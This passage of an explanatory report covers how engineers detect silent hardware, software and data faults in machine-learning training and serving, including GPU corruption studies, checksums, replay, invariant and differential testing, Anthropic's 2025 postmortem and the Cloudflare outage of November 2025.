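A monitor that needs less computation covers other parts of the forward pass, the calculation from input to output. It measures how much the typical size of the numbers has grown or shrunk after attention, and again after the next block of calculations. Training splits the data among several workers that all hold the same model, so the monitor compares each worker's measurement with the median of the others. It raises an alarm if one worker is much further from that median than has been usual recently. The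 system runs this monitor on only four of the model's layers.

The third part prevents damage from bit flips without detecting them. Gradients are usually tiny numbers with many zeros in their exponent bits, and flipping one of those zeros to 1 can make a gradient enormous. TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 2<sup>15</sup> before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same amount. While the gradients are scaled up, more of their exponent bits are 1, so a flip is more likely to shrink the number.

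In tests, the whole system lengthened training steps by 1.65 per cent for a model with 1 billion parameters and by 6.76 per cent for one with 0.6 billion. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training broke down, but protected training ended with a loss within 0.001 of that of a fault-free run.

The recomputation caught every fault in the queries and keys, but detection over the whole forward pass was less complete. The system raised an alarm for 78 to 86 per cent of faults that corrupted 100,000 numbers, but for only 41 to 43 per cent of those that corrupted ten. Many of the misses were in the attention scores and weights, which the model computes after the queries and keys. At the lower intensity, gradient scaling was the main reason training stayed on course. The system raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps.

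The design also assumes that faults are transient, because a permanent one can corrupt both computations in the same way. The experimenters switched off the injected fault when they repeated a step, so they did not test permanent faults.

Xia and colleagues also ran *ATTNChecker* (2024), which protects attention with checksums. Its designers had tested it on four older language models by injecting infinities, NaN and near-infinite numbers. On the 1-billion-parameter model, with ten corrupted numbers per fault, it reduced the largest jump in the loss from 0.123 to 0.037 but did not improve the final loss. It catches only extreme values, so it smooths the loss curve without removing the errors that last. It added 7.65 per cent to the step time on that model and 36.7 per cent on the smaller one.

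### Limiting the range of activations

Range limits are simpler still. Ranger, a method for protecting trained networks, records the largest value each activation layer produces on a fifth of the training data. When the network is in use, Ranger reduces any larger value to that limit. This needs only a comparison for each activation and stops a flipped exponent bit from sending a huge number through the network.

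Ranger may add nothing to a network that already limits its activations. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) tested Ranger on networks that use 8-bit integers and already cut every activation to the 8-bit range. The attacks flipped a high bit in a bias, a stored number that a layer adds to its results, which pushed some activations to the limit of that range on every input. Ranger's limits were the same as the networks' own, so it left those activations unchanged and the attacks succeeded as often as before.

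### Weighing coverage against cost

| Method | Catches or limits | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range limits | Values far outside the normal range | Wrong values within the range | One comparison per activation |
| Checksums | Most large errors in a multiplication, and smaller ones if run before the last rounding | Errors below the tolerance, and faults in other operations | 12 per cent of multiplication time for Gao and colleagues, but up to 225 per cent for Napolean and colleagues |
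| Recomputing chosen steps | Any transient error in those steps | Errors elsewhere, and faults that repeat | 1.65 to 6.76 per cent of training time for all of TrainSDC |
| Recomputing everything | Any error that differs between the two runs | Faults that affect both runs alike | At least double the computation |

After their checksum test, Ma and colleagues concluded that recomputation may be the best way to detect silent errors reliably in training. A driverless car has less time to recompute. The object detector mentioned earlier leaves 7.5 milliseconds per image for all fault protection, and a checksum that added 12 per cent to the detector's running time would use about 3 of those milliseconds. The 12 per cent figure comes from a different chip and covers only multiplication, so the designers would have to measure the increase on their own hardware. They could then repeat only the rare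 multiplication that fails its checksum, using other circuits in case a multiplier is stuck. Because a false alarm would lead to only one repeated multiplication, they could set a tight tolerance.

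## Finding faulty chips during training and restoring a clean state

A training run has time to repeat a suspicious calculation, but it uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, so even very rare defects turn up. The largest published count comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a detection system called AEGIS on the company's language-model training for 35 million GPU-hours. (A GPU, or graphics processor, is the chip that does most of the computation.) They found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.94 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs, which uses 240,000 GPU-hours a day, would have an incident about every eight days.

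Google's earlier estimate, in *Gemini* (2023), is similar. The company expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two on a large fleet of its own chips, but did not give the fleet's size. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every 14 days per 10,000 GPUs.

Incidents at ByteDance became less frequent over time, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the removal of faulty GPUs. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. On 10,000 GPUs, that would be one every 5.6 days and then one every 14.6 days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as a training loss of NaN, so a team without a detector might have noticed only one every seven weeks at that scale.

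### What a faulty machine does to a model

Ma and colleagues, who ran the checksum test described earlier, also measured how the faults in their 15 faulty machines affected training. They paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both at once. A compiler fixed the order of every instruction, so healthy machines produced bit-identical results and any difference had to come from the fault.

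To study single calculations, the researchers overwrote each result on the faulty machine with the healthy machine's result before the next calculation. Twelve of the 15 faulty machines made errors in this test. The worst got about 3 per cent of its attention outputs wrong, while several erred less than once in 100 million outputs. The errors came in bursts, and some were off by more than 100 times the correct value.

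They then let errors build up within a training step and reset the weights afterwards. The resulting error in the gradient was small, at most 5.1 per cent of the gradient's size on the worst machine.

Finally, Ma and colleagues stopped correcting the errors. In pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, the loss on every faulty machine stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's. One machine made no errors for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly. Most machines drifted at similar rates even though some made errors far more often than others. The researchers concluded that a hardware error mainly starts the drift, and training then magnifies it.

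Weights altered by a faulty chip do not necessarily make a model worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on multiple-choice questions. When they did this on faulty machines, the model usually scored about as well as one fine-tuned on a healthy machine, and its answers changed no more than they did when the experimenters shuffled the training data differently. But on a few machines the loss spiked. The model recovered from spikes in the middle of fine-tuning. On one machine the spike came near the end of fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension task, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the model from a healthy machine got 91 per cent right.

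None of the pre-training runs had such a spike, but each used a fairly small model on a single machine. Lei and colleagues describe an incident on about 10,000 GPUs in which the loss and gradients rose sharply. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd (2026) injected faults into the matrix-multiply instructions of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, causing both brief spikes in the loss and lasting differences in the weights. A normal loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the hardware is sound.

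### Screening before use and during maintenance

Engineers can remove many bad chips before a run starts. The cloud provider that supplied Ma and colleagues' machines stress-tests each new machine and uses it for a short training run with known correct results. It tests machines again when customers return them.

Meta runs the dedicated hardware tests described earlier, called Fleetscanner, while a machine is out of service for a repair or a firmware upgrade. Meta also runs short tests, called Ripple, that last from milliseconds to seconds. A third system, Hardware Sentinel, looks for processor cores on which programs raise unusual exceptions, without running any tests. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the test-based methods by 41 per cent.

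Hardware Sentinel did not show that advantage on GPUs at ByteDance. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that it found 17.5 per cent of the defective GPUs they tested from the company's training clusters, fewer than any of the three offline tests they tried. They write that by the time a GPU's logs look abnormal, it is too late.

Zheng and colleagues also studied 23 defective GPUs in detail. Their results show that screening misses many defects because many GPUs start out sound. Only 25 per cent of the confirmed cases appeared in tests before deployment. Another 25 per cent appeared in the first two months of use, 10 per cent within six months, and 40 per cent after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use slowly changed the circuits' electrical resistance. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more of them over time.

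The errors also depend on the data. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on three of the GPUs with inputs of different sizes, one GPU made errors only for certain ranges of values. Four GPUs with matrix-multiplication faults computed correctly in the two 16-bit formats tested but failed in at least one other format, so all four would have passed a test in bfloat16 alone. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked the same as on healthy GPUs.

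Some defects almost never cause errors. Zheng and colleagues repeated the exact work that had raised each alarm and found error rates from 100 per cent down to one in a hundred million. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, a tester would need about 150 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

### Two figures for offline tests

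The two ByteDance papers give very different figures for how well offline tests work. Zheng and colleagues write that synthetic tests miss more than 60 per cent of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues write that the manufacturer's diagnostics find about 70 per cent of defective GPUs, a figure they take from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

The results differ mostly because the studies sampled different GPUs. Zheng and colleagues counted GPUs confirmed as defective in production, and the three offline tests found 20, 30 and 37.5 per cent of them. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics on eight GPUs that had corrupted training, and found only two. They think this 25 per cent is lower than the cited 70 per cent because all eight had passed strict stress tests before entering the training cluster.

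Suppose a fleet has 100 defective GPUs and a test finds 70 of them on the first pass. The test is bad at triggering the faults in the remaining 30, so running it again will find a much smaller share. The 70 per cent figure is therefore more useful to a team testing GPUs for the first time, while the lower figures are more useful to a team checking whether a GPU that has already passed is causing a problem. Neither sample includes defective GPUs that nobody identified.

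### Sensing errors while training runs

AEGIS checks the training calculations themselves for errors. A check quick enough to run all the time will raise false alarms, and a conclusive check takes too long, so AEGIS uses both. A sensor runs the quick check right after a calculation and saves a little evidence if something looks wrong. A verifier examines the evidence later, when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

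One kind of sensor checks computations that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs often discard activations after the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. The two results should match exactly, so the sensor reduces each to a short fingerprint, and the verifier compares the fingerprints. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents. In one case, a single bit of a stored number had changed without triggering the memory's error correction. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, rule out memory as a source of the errors they studied because error-correcting circuits protect it.

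The other kind of sensor uses checksums, taken before the GPU rounds its results to bfloat16. In fault-injection tests, checksums on the rounded results needed errors about 10,000 times larger to reach a similar detection rate. For attention, Lei and colleagues found a cheaper identity. Let P be the matrix of attention weights, dO the gradient that enters the attention step in the backward pass, and dV the gradient for the values. Training computes dV = PᵀdO. Each row of P adds up to 1, so if **1** is a column of ones,

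**1**ᵀdV = (P**1**)ᵀdO = **1**ᵀdO.

The column sums of dV and dO must therefore match, apart from rounding. A mismatch can reveal an error in this multiplication or in several of the steps that produced P. It can't reveal a wrong query or key, because softmax weights add up to 1 whatever the query or key is. Errors of this kind did the most lasting damage in the tests by Xia and colleagues, and AEGIS needs its other checks to catch them.

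When a checksum looks wrong, the sensor usually keeps only the worst row of the multiplication, and the verifier computes that row again. It reports an incident only if the new result differs from the original. Large models often run in stages, with different layers on different GPUs, and each GPU sometimes has to wait for the others. The verifier recomputes rows during these waits.

AEGIS slowed training by 1.6 to 2.4 per cent on average when the checksums ran on every multiplication they cover. In production, Lei and colleagues ran the checksums on only a sample of calculations, which reduced the slowdown to 0.86 per cent. Sampling suits faults that recur on the same GPU, as all the confirmed ones did. Other methods, including periodic replays of whole training tasks, found only one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check.

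Like other checks that repeat work on the same chip, AEGIS can miss a defect that gives the same wrong answer every time. Lei and colleagues report that every incident they saw was irregular. But AEGIS is much better at finding irregular errors than repeatable ones, so the absence of repeatable errors from its records is only weak evidence that they are rare.

### Comparing copies of the model

Comparing different GPUs avoids that problem. Large runs train several copies of the model, called replicas, on different data. After each step the replicas average their gradients and apply the same update, so their weights should stay identical.

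The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, a company that builds coding models, describes two training runs, on 6,144 and 2,048 GPUs, in which the company periodically compared hashes (short fingerprints) of each replica's weights. During one run, Poolside traced corrupted arithmetic to a single machine after the overall size of the gradient had peaked at around a million. The same machine had been used in earlier runs, where smaller activations had kept the symptoms subtle. The hash checks also caught software bugs, including one that left a single replica with some settings stored at a different precision.

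Weight hashes can reveal an error only if it makes the replicas differ. If a GPU computes a wrong gradient and the replicas average it in, they all make the same wrong update and their hashes still match. To catch this, Ma and colleagues suggest having a spare replica repeat the work of a different replica at each step, then comparing the two gradients before averaging. Meta lists a similar scheme among its methods and warns that it needs extra machines and more data movement.

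### Confirming the fault by exact replay

After an alarm, engineers still have to find out whether the hardware is at fault and, if so, which of thousands of GPUs is responsible. Zheng and colleagues describe a GPU that corrupted a count of tokens. The program later crashed at a correct line of code, and the error, about mismatched array sizes, looked like a software bug. In another case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved copy, and the loss spiked in six of the runs, at different steps. Engineers can spend days or weeks looking for a software cause before they suspect a chip.

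Exact replay finds faulty GPUs by running the same work on different GPUs and comparing the results bit by bit. This works only if healthy GPUs always produce identical results. Normally they don't, because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, which can change with the timing of a calculation or the state of the network. To make results repeatable, Zheng and colleagues fixed the random seeds, the choice of routines and the order of communication. They measured a change of less than 0.01 per cent in the time per step, and debugging time fell by 70 per cent.

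SDCHunter replays training in two phases. In the first phase, it splits the replicas into two halves and gives both halves the same data, so that every replica has a twin. It compares hashes of the numbers that pass between the stages of the model, which slows the replay by less than 4 per cent. When twins disagree and there is no majority to show which is wrong, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare machines to find out. This phase takes fewer than 100 training steps. The operators then remove the suspect group of machines, and training resumes within an hour.

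The second phase happens offline. SDCHunter replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, then compares every intermediate result to find the first that differs. This usually identifies a single GPU in less than an hour. Checking the whole cluster in this much detail would be too slow, because hashing the output of every routine adds 684 per cent to the running time. Heavy monitoring can also hide a fault by changing the timing, which made errors rarer on two of the defective GPUs.

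SDCHunter had handled 40 incidents at ByteDance by the time the paper appeared. Zheng and colleagues report that it found every confirmed defective GPU, but that total could not include defects that no method detected. The fault-injection results are a better test. SDCHunter found 91 per cent of the injected faults, after an average of three steps, while monitoring the loss found 16 per cent, after an average of 127.

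A GPU that passes a replay may still be faulty. A defect that shows up once in millions of repetitions will probably not recur in 100 steps, so Zheng and colleagues advise saving the exact work that triggered the alarm and repeating it many times offline.

When training the first Gemini models, Google also used exact replay to isolate wrong computations, scanned idle machines, and kept spare machines ready to take over. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Lei and colleagues report that it used numerical analysis to identify suspicious steps, then reran them.

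### Removing the machine

Finding the exact faulty chip can keep the rest of the cluster waiting. In one incident, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of offline stress tests to find the faulty machines. Their system therefore removes a whole group of suspect machines at once, including some healthy ones, and replaces them with spares that have already run self-checks.

Restarting a suspect GPU does not reliably fix it. Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU after the manufacturer's diagnostics had found a memory fault in it. It then passed every offline test, but a month later it corrupted training again, and the diagnostics reported the same fault.

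### Choosing a clean checkpoint

Once the faulty machine is removed, training has to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the other values needed to resume training. The newest checkpoint loses the least work, but it may be corrupted. For example, if a GPU starts making errors at step 1,000 and the alarm comes at step 1,150, a checkpoint saved at step 1,100 already contains 100 steps of damage. Comparing the file with its stored checksum can't detect this damage, because the checksum only shows whether the file has changed since it was saved, and the values were already wrong by then.

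Wan and colleagues save a checkpoint at every step with less than 0.9 per cent overhead, which greatly reduces the work lost in an ordinary crash. But after silent corruption, the most recent checkpoints may all be bad, so a team also has to keep an older one that it has reason to trust.

If an error is detected quickly enough, training may not have to restart from so far back. Altenbernd's method flags potentially harmful weight updates and recomputes only the latest step. This limited the damage in tests, but it does not help with errors too small to flag.

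*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes an open-source system of the same name that certifies checkpoints by testing the GPUs around the time of each save. Between training steps, GPUs that hold the same part of the model in different replicas repeat one layer's calculations on the same input. They compare short signatures of the results, and SCOUT treats any GPU whose signature differs from that of a strict majority as faulty. This requires at least three GPUs, because a mismatch between two doesn't show which one is wrong. Wang estimates that replaying one of a model's 50 similar layers with three inputs every 20 steps would take 3 / (20 × 50), or 0.3 per cent, of training time.

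If a model's layers always process arrays of the same shape, SCOUT certifies the checkpoint it saves straight after a clean check. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to check because they send each token to a few of many small sub-networks, so the shapes keep changing, and a fault may appear with one shape and not another. SCOUT therefore tests a list of representative shapes, one per check. After a full clean cycle, it saves a candidate checkpoint, but it certifies the candidate only if a second full cycle is also clean, because a fault could have begun during the first cycle, just after SCOUT had tested the one shape that reveals it.

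This caution means repeating more training after a rollback. With 16 shapes and a check every 20 steps, a cycle takes 320 steps. The newest trusted checkpoint is 320 steps old when SCOUT approves it, and 640 steps old just before the next one replaces it. SCOUT goes back that far only after confirmed corruption, or if it can't reach a machine to test it. If a machine is just slow, SCOUT uses the newest checkpoint. After most other failures, it first tests all the shapes and uses the newest checkpoint if they pass.

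In a test on eight GPUs with a two-item list, SCOUT saved a candidate at step 2 and approved it at step 4. Wang injected a fault at step 5, and SCOUT correctly returned to step 2. In a wider set of tests, SCOUT traced all 344 injected numerical errors to the right GPU and raised no alarms in 30 fault-free runs.

Wang injected all of these faults in software, on at most 16 GPUs, and did not measure the effect on overall training speed. SCOUT is also designed for faults that recur under similar conditions. A checkpoint is certified if the replayed calculations agreed when it was saved, but a defect as rare as the rarest at ByteDance would almost certainly go undetected through two cycles of checks. A team with enough storage could also keep several older certified checkpoints and go back further if exact replay shows that the errors began earlier.

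## Catching software and data faults with invariants and known answers

Replaying work on a second chip can't expose a software bug, because every chip that runs the faulty program produces the same wrong numbers. Engineers can instead check the output against a rule that every correct run obeys, an answer recorded in advance, the output of a second program that does the same job, or a known relation between the answers to two inputs.

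### Invariants on a training run

An invariant is a relation that must hold in every correct run. For example, a training program's optimizer updates the model's weights, so the weights should differ before and after it runs. If a programmer gives the optimizer the wrong list of weights, the program runs without an error message, but the model learns nothing. Comparing the weights before and after the first update reveals the bug.

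*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler case from the 2022 training of BLOOM-176B, a language model, on 384 GPUs. The developers had split most layers across several GPUs, but each GPU kept a full copy of certain small layers, and those copies should have stayed identical. A bug in the optimizer limited the size of these layers' gradients on the first GPU only. The copies drifted apart for 10 days before anyone noticed, while the loss and accuracy looked normal. Poolside's comparison of weight hashes checks the same kind of invariant.

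Writing such rules by hand is slow, and training libraries change often. Jiang and colleagues therefore built TrainCheck, which infers rules from programs that are probably correct, such as a library's official examples:

1. It runs the examples and records the library calls, their arguments and hashes of the weights.
2. It fills in templates, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this call always includes that event", to produce candidate rules.
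3. For each candidate, it looks for a condition that separates the recorded cases where the rule holds from those where it fails. If it finds none, it drops the candidate.
4. During the real training run, it checks each remaining rule whenever its condition applies.

TrainCheck kept the BLOOM rule by searching for conditions under which it holds, and limited it to weights that the library had marked as unsplit. In the example runs, weights differed between GPUs 38 times as often as they matched, because most weights are split on purpose. A method that kept only rules with few exceptions would have discarded the rule.

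Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors, which they reproduced from bug reports, forums and similar sources. It caught 18, all within one training iteration of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy and gradient size caught two in total, both cases in which the model had stopped learning entirely. TrainCheck missed a wrong count of training steps and a corrupted checkpoint because it does not track ordinary program variables.

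The result depends on suitable examples. Jiang and colleagues took their rules from official examples for the library in which each error occurred. When they instead drew five programs at random from general tutorials, the average detection rate for the 18 errors was 76 per cent. Only one of 15 tutorials for one library trained a mixture-of-experts model, so a random draw usually produced no rules for that feature.

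On 63 programs with no known bugs, TrainCheck's false positive rate was below 2 per cent when the rules came from five or six examples, and below 5 per cent with two or three. But six examples can produce about 3,000 rules, so even a low rate can mean dozens of false alarms. In one investigation of a real bug, 52 of TrainCheck's 100 alarms were genuine. The researchers quickly dismissed many of the rest, which concerned a function the model had no reason to use. They cut the 3,000 rules to the 100 most useful. Checking 100 rules typically slowed training by less than 2 per cent, but by up to 60 per cent for very small models.

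### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test runs the system on an input whose correct output is already known. To test the operation that sums numbers across GPUs, an engineer can give eight GPUs the numbers 1 to 8, one each, and check that every GPU ends up with 36. A whole training run is harder to test this way, because nobody knows in advance what weights it should produce.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) gets around this by using settings that make the answer obvious. Amazon uses the system it describes, also called Plumbline, to check training software before long runs. In one test, the system trains a released model for a single step with a learning rate of zero, so the weights can't change, and then exports the model. The exported weights must match the original exactly. In another, it sets every weight to NaN before loading a saved model, so any weight that the loader skips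 stays NaN.

In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems in three training frameworks and five models. Thirty-two were silent, and comparisons with a trusted reference found 29 of those first. Trial runs of the full training recipe found 21 problems first, but only one of these was silent. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed every test for stable training. In one silent problem, the software left the token that ends a reply out of the text the model was learning to produce, so the model was never trained to stop, although its loss fell as usual.

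Checking only the shape of data can miss serious errors. When one framework loaded gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, it swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of 32 sub-networks. The matrices were square, so the swap left their shape unchanged and shape checks could not detect the error. Training began with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed its stability tests. A coding agent found the bug by reading the framework's code. An engineer who had a record of the correct starting loss would have seen the problem at the first step.

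### Comparing two implementations

A differential test gives the same input to two programs that should do the same job. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, give an example from vLLM, a program that runs language models quickly for many users. When asked for the total cost of a sandwich order, the model Gemma 3 gave the correct answer of $29 in a reference program but $100 in vLLM. vLLM had limited how far back in the text the model could look in every layer, when the limit should have applied to only some layers. The bug reduced accuracy on one benchmark by nearly 30 per cent, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations.

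Different answers show that a bug exists but not where it is, so Gu and colleagues built a system, Ekka, that compares the values inside the two programs component by component. Sound programs also differ slightly because of rounding. Ekka allows for this by running the reference twice, once in full precision to get *Y* and once in low precision to get *X*<sub>R</sub>. If the program under test gives *X*<sub>T</sub>, the error ratio is

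‖*X*<sub>T</sub> − *Y*‖ / ‖*X*<sub>R</sub> − *Y*‖,

where the bars mean the overall size of a list of numbers. Suppose the full-precision value is 2.000 and the reference gives 2.010 in low precision. A tested program that gives 2.012 has a ratio of 1.2, which rounding can explain. One that gives 2.050 has a ratio of 5 and probably contains a bug.

Gu and colleagues set the threshold at 1.5. In 99 per cent of comparisons between correct components, the ratio was no higher than 1.41, while for components with known bugs it ranged from 3.13 to more than 1,000. Plumbline has a much narrower margin when it compares gradients with a reference. Its threshold is four times the normal noise, but healthy runs reached 3.44 times and some faulty runs reached only 4.35. The comparison still caught bugs that the loss did not show. In one case, with a model split eight ways, the software summed a gradient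 across the GPUs twice, so some weights received eight times the correct gradient.

A second implementation can also catch errors that a loose invariant misses. Wen and colleagues found that when a framework stored weights in bfloat16 and used a very low learning rate, 92 per cent of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old values. Updates that small can be lost to rounding. A check that weights change would still have passed, because the other 8 per cent did. Recomputing the update in higher precision reveals the missing changes.

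Comparing two programs does not reveal a fault they share, because both give the same wrong answer. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which comparing CPU and GPU results missed 30 of 31 silent bugs. A new model may also lack a suitable reference implementation to compare against, which is why Plumbline could not check the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. It needs neither a recorded answer nor a second program. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives the example of squaring, where changing a number's sign must leave its square the same. In a driverless car, mirroring a camera image should move a detected pedestrian from the left side to the matching place on the right. If the pedestrian disappears, the tester knows without labelling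 the image that at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

In symbols, if the system *f* receives inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, the test is

*R*<sub>i</sub>(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*<sub>o</sub>(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

Whenever the inputs are related by *R*<sub>i</sub>, the outputs must be related by *R*<sub>o</sub>. In the car example, both relations are "is the mirror image of".

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 such relations for language tasks and uses 36 of them in about 560,000 tests on three models. Some relations require the answer to change. For instance, if the tester swaps the names in "Ana is Ben's mother", the relationship the model reports should reverse. Others require the answer to stay the same. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether a text implied that a man was performing. It answered "neutral"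 to the original wording and "entailment" to a paraphrase. The correct answer was "neutral", since he could have been playing at home, but the test exposed the fault without using the correct answer.

The models failed 18 per cent of the tests on average. The researchers checked 937 failures by hand, and only about 60 per cent were real faults. In other cases the paraphrase had changed the meaning, or both answers were acceptable. These models are old, so their failure rate is weak evidence about current ones, but ambiguous language will cause false alarms with any model. Terragni therefore recommends running the same tests after each change to a model or prompt and watching for a rise in the failure rate. False alarms matter less here because they affect both the old and new rates. A model that gives the same wrong answer to both wordings will still pass.

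### Three bugs in the service behind Claude

In August and September 2025, three bugs made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers to some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- **Routing:** From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change in how Anthropic balanced the load raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble.
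- **Corrupted output:** From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors.
- **Compiler:** The software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. A change in late August exposed a compiler bug that made this method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

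Anthropic relied on benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups of users. The benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the scores were noisy. Suppose a model normally gets 80 per cent of questions right, and a routing bug affects 0.8 per cent of answers and makes them all wrong. The score falls by about 0.6 percentage points. On a fresh set of 500 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points.

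User reports didn't point to a single cause, because the symptoms varied between platforms. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could examine. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not at first connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic then added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on live systems. Simpler checks might have caught two of the bugs sooner. An invariant that ordinary requests never reach the long-text servers could have caught the routing bug. A differential test comparing the approximate method with the exact one could have caught the compiler bug, if it included the affected batch sizes.

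A similar fault appeared in the coding tool Claude Code in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, a change on 26 March was meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but it deleted the reasoning on every later turn. Claude therefore no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier decisions. Anthropic reported that the change had passed human and automated code reviews and unit tests. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different builds from the public and that the bug appeared only in stale sessions. A test that resumed an idle session and counted deletions over several turns would have exposed the bug.

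### Validating data

Data can be wrong even if all the software is right. Most data validation starts with simple rules, which for the hospital's mammogram records might be:

- **Schema:** every record has the expected fields, with the right types and permitted values.
- **Range:** the patient's age is between 18 and 110.
- **Missing values:** no more than 1 per cent of records lack a label.
- **Freshness:** the newest record is less than a day old.
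- **Volume:** the file has between half and twice the usual number of records.
- **Cross-field:** the values in a record agree with one another.

The following invented record passes the schema and range rules.

| Field | Value | Permitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58 | Whole number from 18 to 110 | Pass |
| Scan date | 12 March 2026 | Any past date | Pass |
| Biopsy result | Malignant | Benign, malignant or none | Pass |
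| Training label | Benign | Benign or malignant | Pass |

A record that pairs a malignant biopsy with a benign label fails the cross-field rule that a malignant biopsy requires a malignant label. If it got through, it would train the network to classify a cancer as benign. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that database researchers often write such rules as one column determining another.

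Some tools generate a schema from earlier datasets and use it to validate later ones, according to *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025). This saves work, but someone should review the schema because a mistake in the earlier data can become a permitted value.

The data as a whole can change even when every record is valid. Feature drift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(*X*), such as when a hospital starts scanning younger patients. Concept drift is a change in the outcomes for given inputs, P(*Y* | *X*), such as when the definition of malignancy changes. Engineers look for feature drift by using a two-sample test to compare recent inputs with older ones. They look for concept drift by comparing prediction errors, so they have to wait for the true outcomes.

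The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common two-sample test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 30 per cent of last month's patients were under 50, compared with 40 per cent of this month's, and the gap is smaller at every other age. The test statistic is then 10 percentage points. With 1,000 patients in each month, chance produces a gap of more than about 6 points only 5 per cent of the time, so the test raises an alarm.

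With a million records in each batch, the threshold falls to about 0.2 points, and the test flags changes too small to matter. A team that tests 200 columns at the 5 per cent level should also expect about ten false alarms on every clean batch. A better alarm threshold is a shift large enough to harm the model's accuracy. A team can find this size by testing the model on deliberately shifted data before release, as two practitioners interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) did with simulated week-by-week changes. Drift tests apply to whole batches, so recognising a single unfamiliar input requires a different kind of score.

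### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. A machine-learning model scores how likely each request is to have come from a bot. The model depends on a feature file, which lists the traits of a request it should consider. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines.

Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change engineers made to a database's access permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the feature file did not specify which part of the database to search, so after the change it began to return duplicate rows. The file grew from about 60 features to more than 200, but the proxy, which handles each request, had memory set aside for only 200.

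The newer version of the proxy checked the limit and detected that the file was too big, but its code did not handle that result, so the proxy crashed and visitors saw error pages. On the older version, the same file caused no visible errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so any website that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors.

Customers saw the first errors at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Finding the cause took much longer. At first only some parts of the database produced bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic recovered at 14:30, after engineers stopped the automatic updates and sent out an earlier file.

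The size limit caught the oversized file, but the response of Cloudflare's proxy caused the outage. Engineers can choose a check and the response to it separately. *TFCheck* (2019), for example, describes a library of training checks that lets the tester decide whether a detected problem logs a warning or stops the run. Cloudflare's proxy could have responded in at least three ways.

| Response | Likely effect |
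|---|---|
| Crash | Error pages for all traffic that needs a bot score |
| Continue without bot scores | Websites stay up but lose this protection against bots |
| Keep the last good file | Websites stay up and scores come from a slightly older file |

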